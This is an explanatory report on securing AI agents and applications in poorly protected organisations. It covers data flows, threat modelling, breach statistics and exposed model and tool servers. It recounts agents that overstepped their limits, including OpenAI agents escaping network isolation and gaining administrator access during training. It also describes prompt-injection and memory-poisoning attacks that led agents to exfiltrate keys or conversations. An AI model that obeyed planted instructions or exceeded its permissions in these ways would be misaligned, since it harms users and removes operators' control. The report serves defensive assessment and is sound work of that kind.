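# Security and human control of AI applications in weakly protected systems

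## What an AI application is made of and why a weak host system matters

An AI application is a product that combines an AI model with the data, software, connected tools and users around it. Examples include a hospital program that flags patients likely to have diabetes and a shop's customer-service assistant. Each runs inside a host system, meaning the computers, network, accounts and procedures of the organisation that uses it. Many host systems are weakly protected because they lack strong login controls, separation between parts of the network, current patches or usable logs. The application inherits those weaknesses and adds two of its own. Outsiders can manipulate its model through the data the model reads, and the application may change or act faster than people can check.

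### One request, from input to action

Take an imaginary retailer that uses an AI application to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and attaches a receipt.

The message is the first part an attacker can reach, and this takes no break-in because the retailer invites strangers to write. A doctored receipt may cause the model to misjudge it (evasion), or may carry hidden text that the model follows as if the retailer had written it (prompt injection). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted published attacks by entry point and found that 56.8 per cent came through the conversation, meaning the user's query and the operator's standing instructions. The survey suggests this may be because researchers can test that entry point without building tools or memory. The figure reflects what researchers have studied, so it is a poor guide to which entry points attackers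 will use.

The application's software then joins the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and any supporting material into a single text, the prompt. The instructions are usually stored in a file or database on the host. Anyone who can edit them there can change what the application is told to do without needing access to the model.

The prompt goes to the model, in this case a large language model (LLM), which generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Marcus Comiter pointed out in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Harvard policy report, that a model is a digital file which a thief can copy like any other, and that organisations do not always treat it as sensitive. An attacker who reached the training data earlier could have corrupted what the model learned (data poisoning). An attacker can also steal a model without access to the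 file. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) that an adversary can extract a model by watching how its predictions vary with different inputs. If the retailer rents its model from a vendor, the file is stored elsewhere, and an attacker on the host would look for the access key instead.

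To answer the customer, the application looks up the refund policy in a document store and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Anyone who can write to that store can change the policy the model receives. In a weakly protected organisation, every employee account may have write access, including stolen accounts.

Many applications also keep a memory of notes that carry over from one session to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a complaints system in which a poisoned attachment adds a false "learned fact" to memory, that refunds in a certain category need no review. Every later complaint in that category is handled with the same error. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes the attacker is a regular user with no direct access to the memory store, whose planted records later mislead other users.

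The last part of the application is its tools, the functions it uses to read the order database, send email or issue a payment. Each tool needs a credential, such as a password or key, which an attacker can steal. An attacker can also take over the tool and send false results to the model. Some agents choose tools at runtime from plain-language descriptions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a malicious server can supply a harmful tool under a harmless description. The host should record each payment, but an intruder who can write to the logs can delete the record.

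That work also claims that the attack surface, meaning the places an attacker can reach, grows multiplicatively with such additions. It gives no count to support this, but the refund case makes it plausible. A poisoned attachment does limited damage until the application stores it in memory, and the stored content does the retailer little harm until a payment tool acts on it.

### Predictors, chatbots and agents

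For security, the main difference between AI applications is what they can change in the world. A predictor returns a label or a score. Papernot's example was a model that reads medical records and sorts patients into diabetic, anorexic and healthy. Such a model changes nothing by itself, so a wrong answer does harm only through the doctor or software that acts on it. That protection is easily lost by connecting the predictor to a device, as with a face recogniser that unlocks a staff entrance.

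A chatbot produces text for a person to read. That text can mislead the person or reveal information from the chatbot's prompt and data. If other software accepts it unchecked, the text can also affect that software.

An agent chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) lists reading files, running code, querying databases and sending messages as typical actions, with privileges (permissions to read, change or run something) that range from read-only access to control over a whole system. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say that agents pursue loosely specified goals, make long-term plans and work without continuous human intervention, and that some create further agents for parts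 of a task.

Product names are a bad guide to what an AI application can do. A "chatbot" that can send email is an agent, and an assessor learns more from a list of its privileges than from its marketing material.

### Harm runs both ways

Security engineers group harms under confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (it works when people need it). A weak host puts all three at risk for the AI application. According to Comiter, an intruder who breaks confidentiality gets the model or its dataset and can use either to craft inputs that fool the model, while an intruder who breaks integrity can change the dataset and poison the next model. The application also becomes unavailable when its server stops. The host also holds the application's credentials, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners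 warn that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

A weak host system matters more than it did a year or two ago, because attackers now have AI agents too. Agentic offensive frameworks, collections of AI agents that probe systems for weaknesses, began as legitimate testing tools. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to their criminal use with *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency found that the frameworks exploited default or leaked credentials, weak programming interfaces and misconfigured infrastructure, which are the faults of a weakly protected host, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports. By then, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous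 incidents" in federal, state and local government and in critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

In the same article, Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that being small or obscure no longer protects against attack. He reasons that skilled human attackers were scarce and went after valuable targets, whereas agents are cheap enough to search anybody's custom applications and forgotten web addresses. He gives no measurements, but a newly installed AI application, with custom code and a set of live keys, is the kind of thing such a search would find.

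Harm in the other direction starts with the application's own privileges. The agencies' guidance gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can use the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted identity performed every action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

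Those cases are invented, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses a real attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys on the developer's machine and send them out with `ping`, an ordinary network command that the product mistakenly allowed to run without human approval.

The second direction does not require an attacker either. The same work discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off, used a shared service for software packages to get round network restrictions. Without direction from anyone outside, they compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI had tried to isolate these runs from one another and from the internet,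 whereas an organisation with a flat network, where every machine can reach every other, has no such barrier.

### An application that is no longer the one people approved

Approval applies to an application as it was on a certain day, but an adaptive system keeps changing afterwards through retraining, stored memory or edits to its own configuration. Its behaviour in use can then differ from the behaviour that people tested. Engineers call this drift, and it can happen overnight. In the SpAIware attack, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also examines, a malicious document or website planted instructions in the memory of the ChatGPT app for Mac computers, and the app then sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. A check of the software version would not have found the change, because it was in the memory.

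An agent's surroundings can also change. In the procurement scenario, the organisation reviews the agent's permissions only once, at deployment, but other agents gradually come to rely on its output. By the time the attacker uses the agent, it has more influence than it did when the reviewers approved it.

### The dispute over whether this is ordinary cyber security

In their May 2026 guidance, agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) say that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should secure them within their existing frameworks. AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and exchange data with other services, so they face many of the same threats as other IT systems. As an organisation uses AI in more of its work, AI risks become harder to separate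 from other risks. Existing frameworks also contain proven principles, such as layered defence, identity management, monitoring and incident response, which an organisation can apply throughout the life of the application. An organisation that already struggles to run its security programme is also unlikely to manage a separate one for AI.

According to Comiter's Belfer Center report, an ordinary software vulnerability is a mistake that is generally easy to correct once found, but an attack on a learning algorithm can succeed without any mistake. The model learns statistical patterns from a finite set of examples, and an attacker can invent endless variations that the set never contained. A few pieces of tape can therefore make the model misread a stop sign. Because the model depends wholly on its data, attackers can also compromise it through that data. Its workings are so opaque that operators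 may be unable to tell an attack from poor performance. These weaknesses are widely known, but nobody has a fix for them.

Comiter wrote about the systems of 2019, mostly image classifiers, and said that their flaws "currently" had no fix. The claim still seems to hold for language models. Writing for the NCSC in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes prompt injection as a more fundamental problem than classic software vulnerabilities, because current models enforce no security boundary inside the prompt. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the agency as seeing "a good chance" that such attacks will never disappear. The NCSC also co-wrote the May 2026 guidance, so its publications provide evidence for both camps.

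Comiter and the agencies disagree less than the slogans suggest. Comiter accepts that conventional defences make some attacks harder, since many attacks depend on stolen models or altered data. The agencies accept that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models and are harder to secure than traditional digital systems. They still disagree about whether frameworks developed for repairable parts can accommodate one that nobody knows how to repair.

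*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the best argument for confining the model as an operating system confines programs. An operating system treats every program as possibly hostile, and designers can treat the model the same way by having separate, predictable software check each action against a written policy. This software blocks a forbidden action whether an attacker, an error or the model's own objectives caused it. The paper identifies the policy as the weak point, because nobody yet has a reliable way to turn a request in ordinary language into exact rules.

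*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is hard to give an agent only the permissions it needs. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions in advance. An agent asked to comment on one entry in a project tracker should have write access to one comment box and nothing else, but its next request will require different permissions. A second model could make these decisions, but it would also make mistakes. If it correctly refuses 99 per cent of the time, attackers can search for the cases it gets wrong. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) adds that an agent may be entitled to use a piece of data but pass it to the wrong tool, which fixed access rules will not catch.

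Papernot gave a third answer at the 2019 workshop. He thought machine learning was significantly different from ordinary computing and saw this as good news, because much of it can be expressed mathematically, like cryptography, and people might one day prove things about its security. Language models have not reached that point, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still lists provably separating instructions from data as an open research problem.

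The disagreement affects what an organisation does first. The agencies think it should put logins, access rights, monitoring and incident plans in order and apply them to the AI application. Comiter would begin with a suitability test that weighs how open the task is to attack, how much damage an attack would do and whether a method without AI would work. The organisation may then decide to use no AI at all. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is more cautious than their general position implies.

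## Assessing the host system before deployment

An organisation can start its assessment with the host system or with the suitability of the task. Either way, the assessor needs to know which AI tools the organisation already runs, where its data goes, how well the host is protected and what harm each action of the new application could cause.

The example is a fictional water company that wants an agent to read emails from suppliers, file their invoices, update delivery dates and answer routine questions. Its managers believe that the computers controlling the pumps are on a separate network.

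### Finding the AI already in use

Some of the company's staff are probably using AI without permission, which security staff call shadow AI. A typical case is an analyst who pastes customer records into a consumer chatbot. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that a written policy will not detect such use, and suggests checking outgoing network traffic, data from staff browsers, logs from single sign-on (one login for many services) and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

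If a weakly protected host keeps no useful traffic or login records, expense claims are the best place to start looking for AI tools. They don't show free tools, and nothing on the company's systems will show a chatbot on an employee's own phone, so the assessor also has to ask people what they use. Employees will answer more honestly if they know that nobody will punish them for what they report.

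The search should also cover software that the company bought for other reasons, because a vendor can add an AI function in an update. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 29 per cent of organisations with a security incident involving AI traced it to AI that a vendor supplied as an online service. Another 19 per cent named vendor software on their own premises, and the rest were split evenly between open-source models and models trained in-house. An inventory of the company's own servers would miss the online services.

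A register records the owner and purpose of each tool found, the data it reads, the accounts it uses, where it stores its output and who approved it. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key not listed.

### Mapping data flows and accounts

The assessor next draws the route that data takes. At the water company, an email passes from the supplier to the mail server, then to the agent, then to a model on a vendor's computers. The agent's answer comes back to the supplier database, from which the payment system takes its bank details. At every step the assessor notes who can write there, who can read there and which account the step runs under.

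The accounts often cause more trouble than the data. If the agent logs in as one of the purchasing clerks, nobody reading the logs can tell its actions from hers, and it can open everything she can. The agencies want every agent to have its own identity and keys. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that only 46 per cent of organisations secure the service accounts, keys and other machine credentials in their AI workflows.

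The assessor can then use the map for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how somebody could misuse these connections. The agencies describe a phishing email whose hidden text persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. On the water company's map, that email enters through a mailbox open to anyone. The agent reads it, and if its account is allowed to download files, the malware arrives on the agent's machine. How far it spreads depends on what that machine can reach. For each step, the assessor writes down what would stop the attack and what would record it. A blank entry shows a missing control.

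Published catalogues help assessors identify attacks they have not thought of. The agencies recommend MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP GenAI Security Project for attacks on AI systems, and MITRE ATT&CK for ordinary intrusions. They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, because some failures come from the way sound components interact. The analyst starts from a loss, such as a treatment works running out of chlorine, and asks which commands could cause it if given wrongly, too late or not at all. This would reveal the risk of an agent moving a delivery date because it misread an email, even though no attacker is involved.

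### Checking the host against Appendix A

Appendix A of the agencies' guidance lists the security prerequisites for introducing AI agents, under the headings of design and development. The entries are short, and an organisation can easily tick them off without learning anything, so it learns more by turning each one into a test. The tests below are examples for the water company and do not come from the guidance.

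| Prerequisite in Appendix A | Test at the water company |
|---|---|
| Strong authentication | Try to open the supplier mailbox with a password alone |
| Least privilege, limited by resource, operation and time | List everything the agent's account can open and compare it with the task |
| Credentials that expire when the job ends | Search scripts and settings files for stored keys, and find out when anyone last changed them |
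| A sandbox (a closed environment for running software) | Check whether the agent's machine has a route to the payroll files or the pump controls |
| Integrity and freshness checks on messages | Send yesterday's order a second time and see whether the system accepts it |
| Only components that the owner fully understands | Ask the owner what each component can set off elsewhere |
| Incident plans that staff regularly test | Time how long it takes to disable the agent's account |

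The test for a route to the pump controls may embarrass the managers, since a network diagram shows only what somebody intended.

Appendix A gives little guidance on assessing a neglected host. Most of its entries concern how people build the application, and none deals separately with patching, backups or log storage, so an assessor should add these. The appendix also does not rank its entries by importance, so the organisation must decide which failures block deployment. A sensible rule is to block deployment for any failure that would let an intruder act as the agent or let the agent act without leaving a record.

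### How often access controls are missing

IBM's yearly breach surveys are the best-known evidence on such gaps. IBM sponsors and analyses them, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen per cent of the organisations (about 78) reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those (about 76) said they lacked proper AI access controls.

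The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations and breaches from March 2025 to February 2026. More than 20 per cent of the organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). The most common causes were in the surrounding systems. Compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces accounted for 27 per cent of cases, and badly configured cloud services for another 27 per cent. This supports the agencies' view that much of AI security is ordinary security. Of the organisations with AI breaches, 92 per cent lacked proper access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

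That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other organisations also lacked the controls. IBM reports that only 40 per cent of all organisations in the 2026 survey used access controls on AI models and data. If 21 per cent had an AI breach, as Emerging Europe's article reports, a rough calculation gives about 126 organisations with a breach, of which some 116 lacked controls. About half of the other 476 also lacked them. On these estimates, about 32 per cent of the organisations without controls had an AI breach, compared with about 4 per cent of those with them.

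That gap is large but probably inflated, because the two percentages seem to come from different questions, only one of which contains the word "proper". Someone whose AI system has just been breached is unlikely to call its controls proper. Organisations that hardly use AI narrow the gap, because they have neither controls nor anything to breach.

Reported security incidents involving unapproved AI rose more steeply. In the 2025 survey, 20 per cent of organisations reported one and 11 per cent were unsure. Emerging Europe reports that the figure for 2026 was 43 per cent. Ponemon draws a new sample every year, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the same organisations got worse. Only 29 per cent of the 2026 sample ran regular audits for unapproved AI, so many of the others may have had incidents they never noticed.

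IBM states that its sample is not statistical, so margins of error do not apply, and that nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part were different. IBM believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes and therefore represents weakly protected ones poorly. Because every organisation in it had suffered a breach, the survey cannot show how likely a breach is. The survey also counts only events that put records at risk, so it might leave out a case where an agent was tricked into paying a false invoice.

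The survey numbers are very small for any single country or industry. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach in the Benelux Rises* (2026) covers 34 organisations. The 2025 survey grouped utilities with oil and gas companies in an energy category of about 48 organisations. If AI breaches were as common in that group as elsewhere, it had about six. The water company can learn from these surveys that missing access controls are common and worth checking first, but it cannot use the surveys to estimate its own risk.

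### Rating each action

The agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Each action needs its own rating, because a single grade for the whole agent hides the one action that could ruin the company. The following ratings for the water company's agent are invented examples.

| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of error or attack | Can staff undo it? |
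|---|---|---|---|
| File an email under a heading | Low: an order waits a day | High | Yes |
| Draft a reply for a clerk to send | Low | Medium | Yes, until she sends it |
| Send a reply itself | Medium: it may reveal prices or contracts | Medium | No |
| Move a delivery date | Medium: chemicals arrive late | Medium | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High: the next payment goes to a thief | Low | Rarely, once the bank has paid |

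Likelihood is the least reliable column, since attackers can change it. Where the company is guessing at it, the company should decide based on impact and reversibility. A change of bank details is unlikely on any given day, but it needs a person's approval or should be left off the list of actions the agent can take. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

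Some actions are also more dangerous in combination. Reading contracts is harmless if the agent can only draft emails, but if it can also send them, it can send the contracts to anyone. The assessor should therefore go through the list again and consider the actions in pairs.

### Pricing the risk of supplier emails

A rough calculation can show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. All the figures in this example are assumptions. The agent reads 50,000 supplier emails a year, 1 in 10,000 carries hidden instructions, 20 per cent of those instructions succeed, and each success costs 40,000 euros, about the amount of one diverted payment. A human check would catch 90 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

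Expected yearly loss = emails × share with hidden instructions × share that succeed × cost of a success × share that the check misses

The company receives 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 malicious emails a year, of which 20 per cent, or one, succeeds. The check lets only a tenth of the resulting loss through, so it reduces the expected loss from 40,000 euros a year to 4,000.

An expected loss is an average, and few years will match it. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the unchecked company would have no loss in about 37 per cent of years and at least two successful attacks in about 26 per cent. A first year without losses would therefore be weak evidence that the company is safe.

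The formula multiplies its terms, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The most important input is therefore the one the company knows least about. The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are also assumptions.

| Input | Assumed value | Possible range | Expected yearly loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails read | 50,000 | 45,000 to 55,000 | 36,000 to 44,000 |
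| Share with hidden instructions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 to 400,000 |
| Share that succeed | 20% | 5% to 50% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cost of a success | 40,000 euros | 10,000 to 200,000 euros | 10,000 to 200,000 |
| Share caught by the check, if there is one | 90% | 50% to 99% | 20,000 down to 400 |

With these ranges, the frequency of malicious emails matters most because it changes the result a hundredfold. IBM's surveys do not help narrow this range. In 2025, 17 per cent of the organisations with an AI incident (about 13) named prompt injection, but this figure does not give a rate per email.

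The company could search last year's mail for hidden text. If it found none in 50,000 emails, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 16,700, using the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number examined. The expected loss without a check would then be below 24,000 euros. But last year's rate may understate the risk, because the company had no agent to attack then. One persistent attacker who learns of the agent could send 50 emails with hidden text in an afternoon, enough to reach the top of the range.

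It is better to focus on limiting the damage a successful attack can do, because the company can control that. If the agent cannot alter bank details, an attacker cannot use hidden instructions to make it divert a payment, however many they send.

If the check catches 80 per cent instead of 90, the remaining loss doubles to 8,000 euros, and people who approve a long run of harmless requests may catch even less. If a clerk spent one minute on each of the 50,000 emails at 40 euros an hour, the check would cost about 33,000 euros and save 36,000. At a minute and a half per email, it would cost more than it saved. It makes more sense to check only the few proposed actions that could do harm.

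### Choosing what to deploy

The company can now refuse the agent, repair the host first, deploy the agent with read-only access, or let it take a limited set of actions. It can also choose different options for different parts of the task.

An organisation is right to refuse deployment when a mistake would be unbearable or irreversible and nobody could catch it in time, or when something simpler would do the job. The agencies ask organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. For example, suppliers could pick a delivery date from a calendar on a web form, which contains no language model for an attacker to trick.

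The company should decide which tests the host must pass before the agent gets an account, because repairs tend to drag on while the project continues. If the host fails one of these tests, the company should fix the problem and run the tests again before creating the account. For example, a supplier mailbox protected only by a password needs repair because anyone who guesses the password can read what the agent reads and delete the evidence.

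A read-only agent can sort and summarise emails but cannot change records or send anything. It still carries some risk, because a clerk may act on a false summary, and an agent that can open web links can leak data through the addresses it visits. Running the agent read-only for a few months lets the company gather evidence about its mail and the agent's mistakes before either can do much damage.

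Limited actions come last, and they should have little impact and be easy to reverse, such as moving a delivery date by no more than two days. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding an agent's access in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it further and when to reduce it.

A favourable assessment is still subject to the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They leave each organisation to decide which tasks are low-risk. They also describe controls for high-stakes actions, such as human approval as well as agreement between several agents, so they evidently expect some organisations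 to go beyond their advice.

IBM reports that more than half of the breached organisations already use agents to detect and contain threats. An agent that cuts off the wrong server can halt a business. IBM's recommendations differ from those of the agencies. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) assumes that organisations will use agents and calls for narrow permissions that software enforces while the agent runs, with records that tie each action to a responsible person. This approach gives more weight to the controls around a task than to the task's sensitivity.

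Another argument for wider use is the cost of holding back. Breaches cost an average of 1.93 million dollars less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work than at those that used none. Emerging Europe objects that the survey does not control for the maturity of the security programme, and that mature organisations may both buy these tools and contain breaches faster for other reasons. The figure also covers automation of every kind, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular.

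IBM, which sells security products of this sort, may be right that wider deployment is justified in an organisation that has such controls and tests them. A weakly protected organisation lacks those controls, so the argument does not apply to it. The agencies' limit is the safer default there, even if it rules out some uses that would have gone well.

The water company does not clearly fall within that limit. Sorting supplier mail is riskier than it sounds because invoices contain bank details and a late chemical delivery can affect the water supply. The company could defensibly repair the mailbox login first, then give the agent read-only access to delivery notices and leave invoices to the clerks.

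## Securing the service and its third-party components

The water company's assessment covered the mailboxes, accounts and networks it already had. Installing the agent adds software: a server that runs the model (unless the company rents one), a tool server through which the agent looks up suppliers, databases for its records, and packages written by programmers the company doesn't know. An attacker can compromise any of these without knowing anything about AI.

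### Five common faults

The simplest fault is an interface that accepts requests without a login. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, studied Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computers. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can connect to it can use the model and download, copy or delete models. An assessor finds such interfaces by sending a request without credentials, from outside the network, to every address in the application's documentation and code. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends letting a model server accept connections only from its own machine where possible, and putting remote access behind a virtual private network (VPN) or a proxy that requires a login.

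Permissive defaults can create the same opening, so someone who follows the standard instructions may expose a model server without noticing. Ollama's ordinary installer accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The official version for Docker, a system for running packaged software, accepts them from any network when started with the standard command, and many tutorials recommend a setting with the same effect. The assessor should list the ports on which the machine actually accepts connections, since the settings file may not show them all. The company can then name the permitted address in the start command and block everything else at a firewall outside the machine.

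A third fault is storing keys in configuration files. TrendAI, a security company, found 492 servers without login or encryption. They used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to tools. In the worst arrangement TrendAI describes, the server's configuration contains the database password and every client gets the same access. An attacker can then reach the database through the server without stealing the password. Scanning programs can search code and settings for text that looks like a key. They should also search old versions, because a deleted key stays in the history. Whoever finds a key should cancel it, issue a replacement and keep the new key in a store built for secrets.

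An unprotected database exposes whatever the application has recorded. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how a researcher named Fowler found an AI service's databases unprotected. They included voice recordings, which criminals could use to clone people's voices. The service had made the damage worse by logging every interaction for training or quality checks. An assessor should try to open each database from outside, then log in as an ordinary user and ask for someone else's records. The remedies are a login, a private network address and shorter logs.

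Unpatched software is easy to find by comparing version numbers with the maker's security notices, but owners seldom update it. Xu and colleagues followed five Ollama flaws and found that only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent of the addresses running an affected version had upgraded by the end of the study. These figures are approximate because an address can pass to another machine. The share of servers open to one login bypass still fell from 61 to 41 per cent in two months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that owners are patching. For each installation, the company needs a named person responsible for patching and a deadline.

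### What internet scans can show

From February 2025 to February 2026, Xu and colleagues probed every address in IPv4, the older and more common internet addressing system, once a day. They counted an address only if it replied as Ollama does, and then requested its version and list of models. They found 13,254 addresses on an average day and 152,137 different addresses over the year, 26.4 per cent of which appeared on only one day.

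*Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days of scanning, a figure The Hacker News (2026) reported in January. Far fewer servers were probably open at any one time. SentinelLABS also reports that more than 48 per cent of hosts advertised tool calling, and rates tools without a login as the most severe risk it found. Advertised tool calling means that a model can request an action, but it doesn't show which tools, if any, the owner has connected.

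Counts of tool servers vary even more. Goldberg reports 1,862 MCP servers in *Exposing the Unseen*. The security firm Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the risk-rating firm Bitsight had found about 1,000 with no authorisation controls. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* gives 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Censys had started looking only on 24 April, so much of the increase may come from its scanners finding servers that were already online.

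A reachable server is not always exploitable, and the scans differ in how far they tested this. Censys read the tool lists but did not run any tools. It found 687 services that listed tools for controlling a computer, about 90 of them with tools named `run_command` or similar. Another server, named "prod-corp-mcp-server", offered what looked like production settings and keys on 18 hosts, but Censys thinks it was most likely a decoy or a fabricated test.

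In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent an opening MCP message to 28,715 candidates from two security search engines. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55 per cent offered their tools without a login. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could read over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

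For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) actively tested 414 servers in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities, affecting at most 16 per cent of those servers. The better-known figure is that 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting one program access to another, but a server without OAuth may still require a key, as 29 per cent of Zhou's did. Padilla is an independent researcher who used his own tool, and 49 of the 68 findings were still under embargo when he published, so outsiders can't yet check most of them. Some of the evidence is indirect. In one case, he inferred that a server had contacted its cloud provider's internal credentials service because a reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3.

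The 16 per cent figure may also understate the danger, since an attacker can use an open `run_command` tool without any further vulnerability. Requiring a login does not guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test. Automated scanners, by contrast, overstate the danger. *Rethinking MCP Security* reports that they rated 96.89 per cent of MCP servers risky, but fewer than half of the alerts that researchers checked by hand were correct.

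SecuritySenses reports that decoys run by the threat-monitoring firm GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions against exposed language-model servers between October 2025 and January 2026. The water company should scan its own addresses from outside its network before it connects the agent, and again after every change. If it rents cloud machines, its provider may be able to help. Xu and colleagues found that ten providers hosted 46.69 per cent of the exposed Ollama deployments they observed, and they suggest that providers warn their customers and change the defaults.

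### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that acts on its owner's files, browser and accounts. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) call it and its many imitators insecure by default. Such agents read material from strangers, continue tasks without being prompted, accept extensions and often run with the owner's credentials. Each of these features is manageable on its own, but together they allow a weak login or a careless default to lead to actions on the owner's machine. The paper is an argument about design and contains no measurements.

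CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 live OpenClaw instances on 31 March 2026, well below the February peak. It attributes the drop to public warnings and changes by some operators. Most of the hosts also had remote login open to the internet, and about half ran web servers, so an intruder could reach the agent's keys through an old website on the same machine. The count covers instances that answered a probe and does not show how many would have followed a stranger's instructions.

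Moltbook is an online community where agents of this kind exchange tutorials and working knowledge. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Moltbook and OpenClaw as a case study of real security failures in open-source agents. Moltbook's design alone gives a company reason to stay away, because its tutorials are instructions from strangers that an agent with permission to install software could carry out. The water company's agent has no reason to use Moltbook, and a firewall rule can block access to it.

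### The dispute over McKinsey's Lilli

Large firms with professional security staff make the same mistakes. The security start-up CodeWall claims in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that on 28 February 2026, within two hours and without a password, its autonomous agent gained read and write access to the production database of Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey.

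By CodeWall's account, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 interface addresses, 22 of which required no login. One of them saved users' searches to the database. The programmers had prevented the search text from becoming part of a database command, but had not protected the field names. The agent put commands in the field names, a technique called SQL injection. It used the error messages to correct its attempts, and after fifteen rounds it was receiving live data. A widely used scanner, OWASP's ZAP, had missed the flaw.

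CodeWall says that 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts were accessible. The database also contained Lilli's standing instructions, so an intruder could have used a single command to change the advice that consultants received.

McKinsey (2026) replied on 11 March, confirming the vulnerability and saying that it had fixed it within hours. It also said that it and an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

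The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. CodeWall lists what an attacker could have reached and says it looked only at what it needed to prove the flaw, while McKinsey describes what investigators found had been accessed. McKinsey's statement does not address the number of messages or the writable instructions. Both companies have an interest in how the incident is seen, since CodeWall sells the agent it used and benefits from a large number, and McKinsey benefits if the matter attracts little attention. The flaw is well established, but CodeWall is the only source for the scale of the exposure.

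Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that these were classic application failures that happened to affect an AI system. According to a Promptfoo analysis cited by Digital Health Insights, the failure affected more of the system than usual because the instructions, reference documents, settings and chat history shared one backend. This is easy to avoid for the instructions, because the running application only needs to read them. It should have no permission to change them, and a separate log should record every edit. CodeWall's warning that a changed prompt leaves no trace applies to systems without such a log.

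### How quickly attackers reach a weak host

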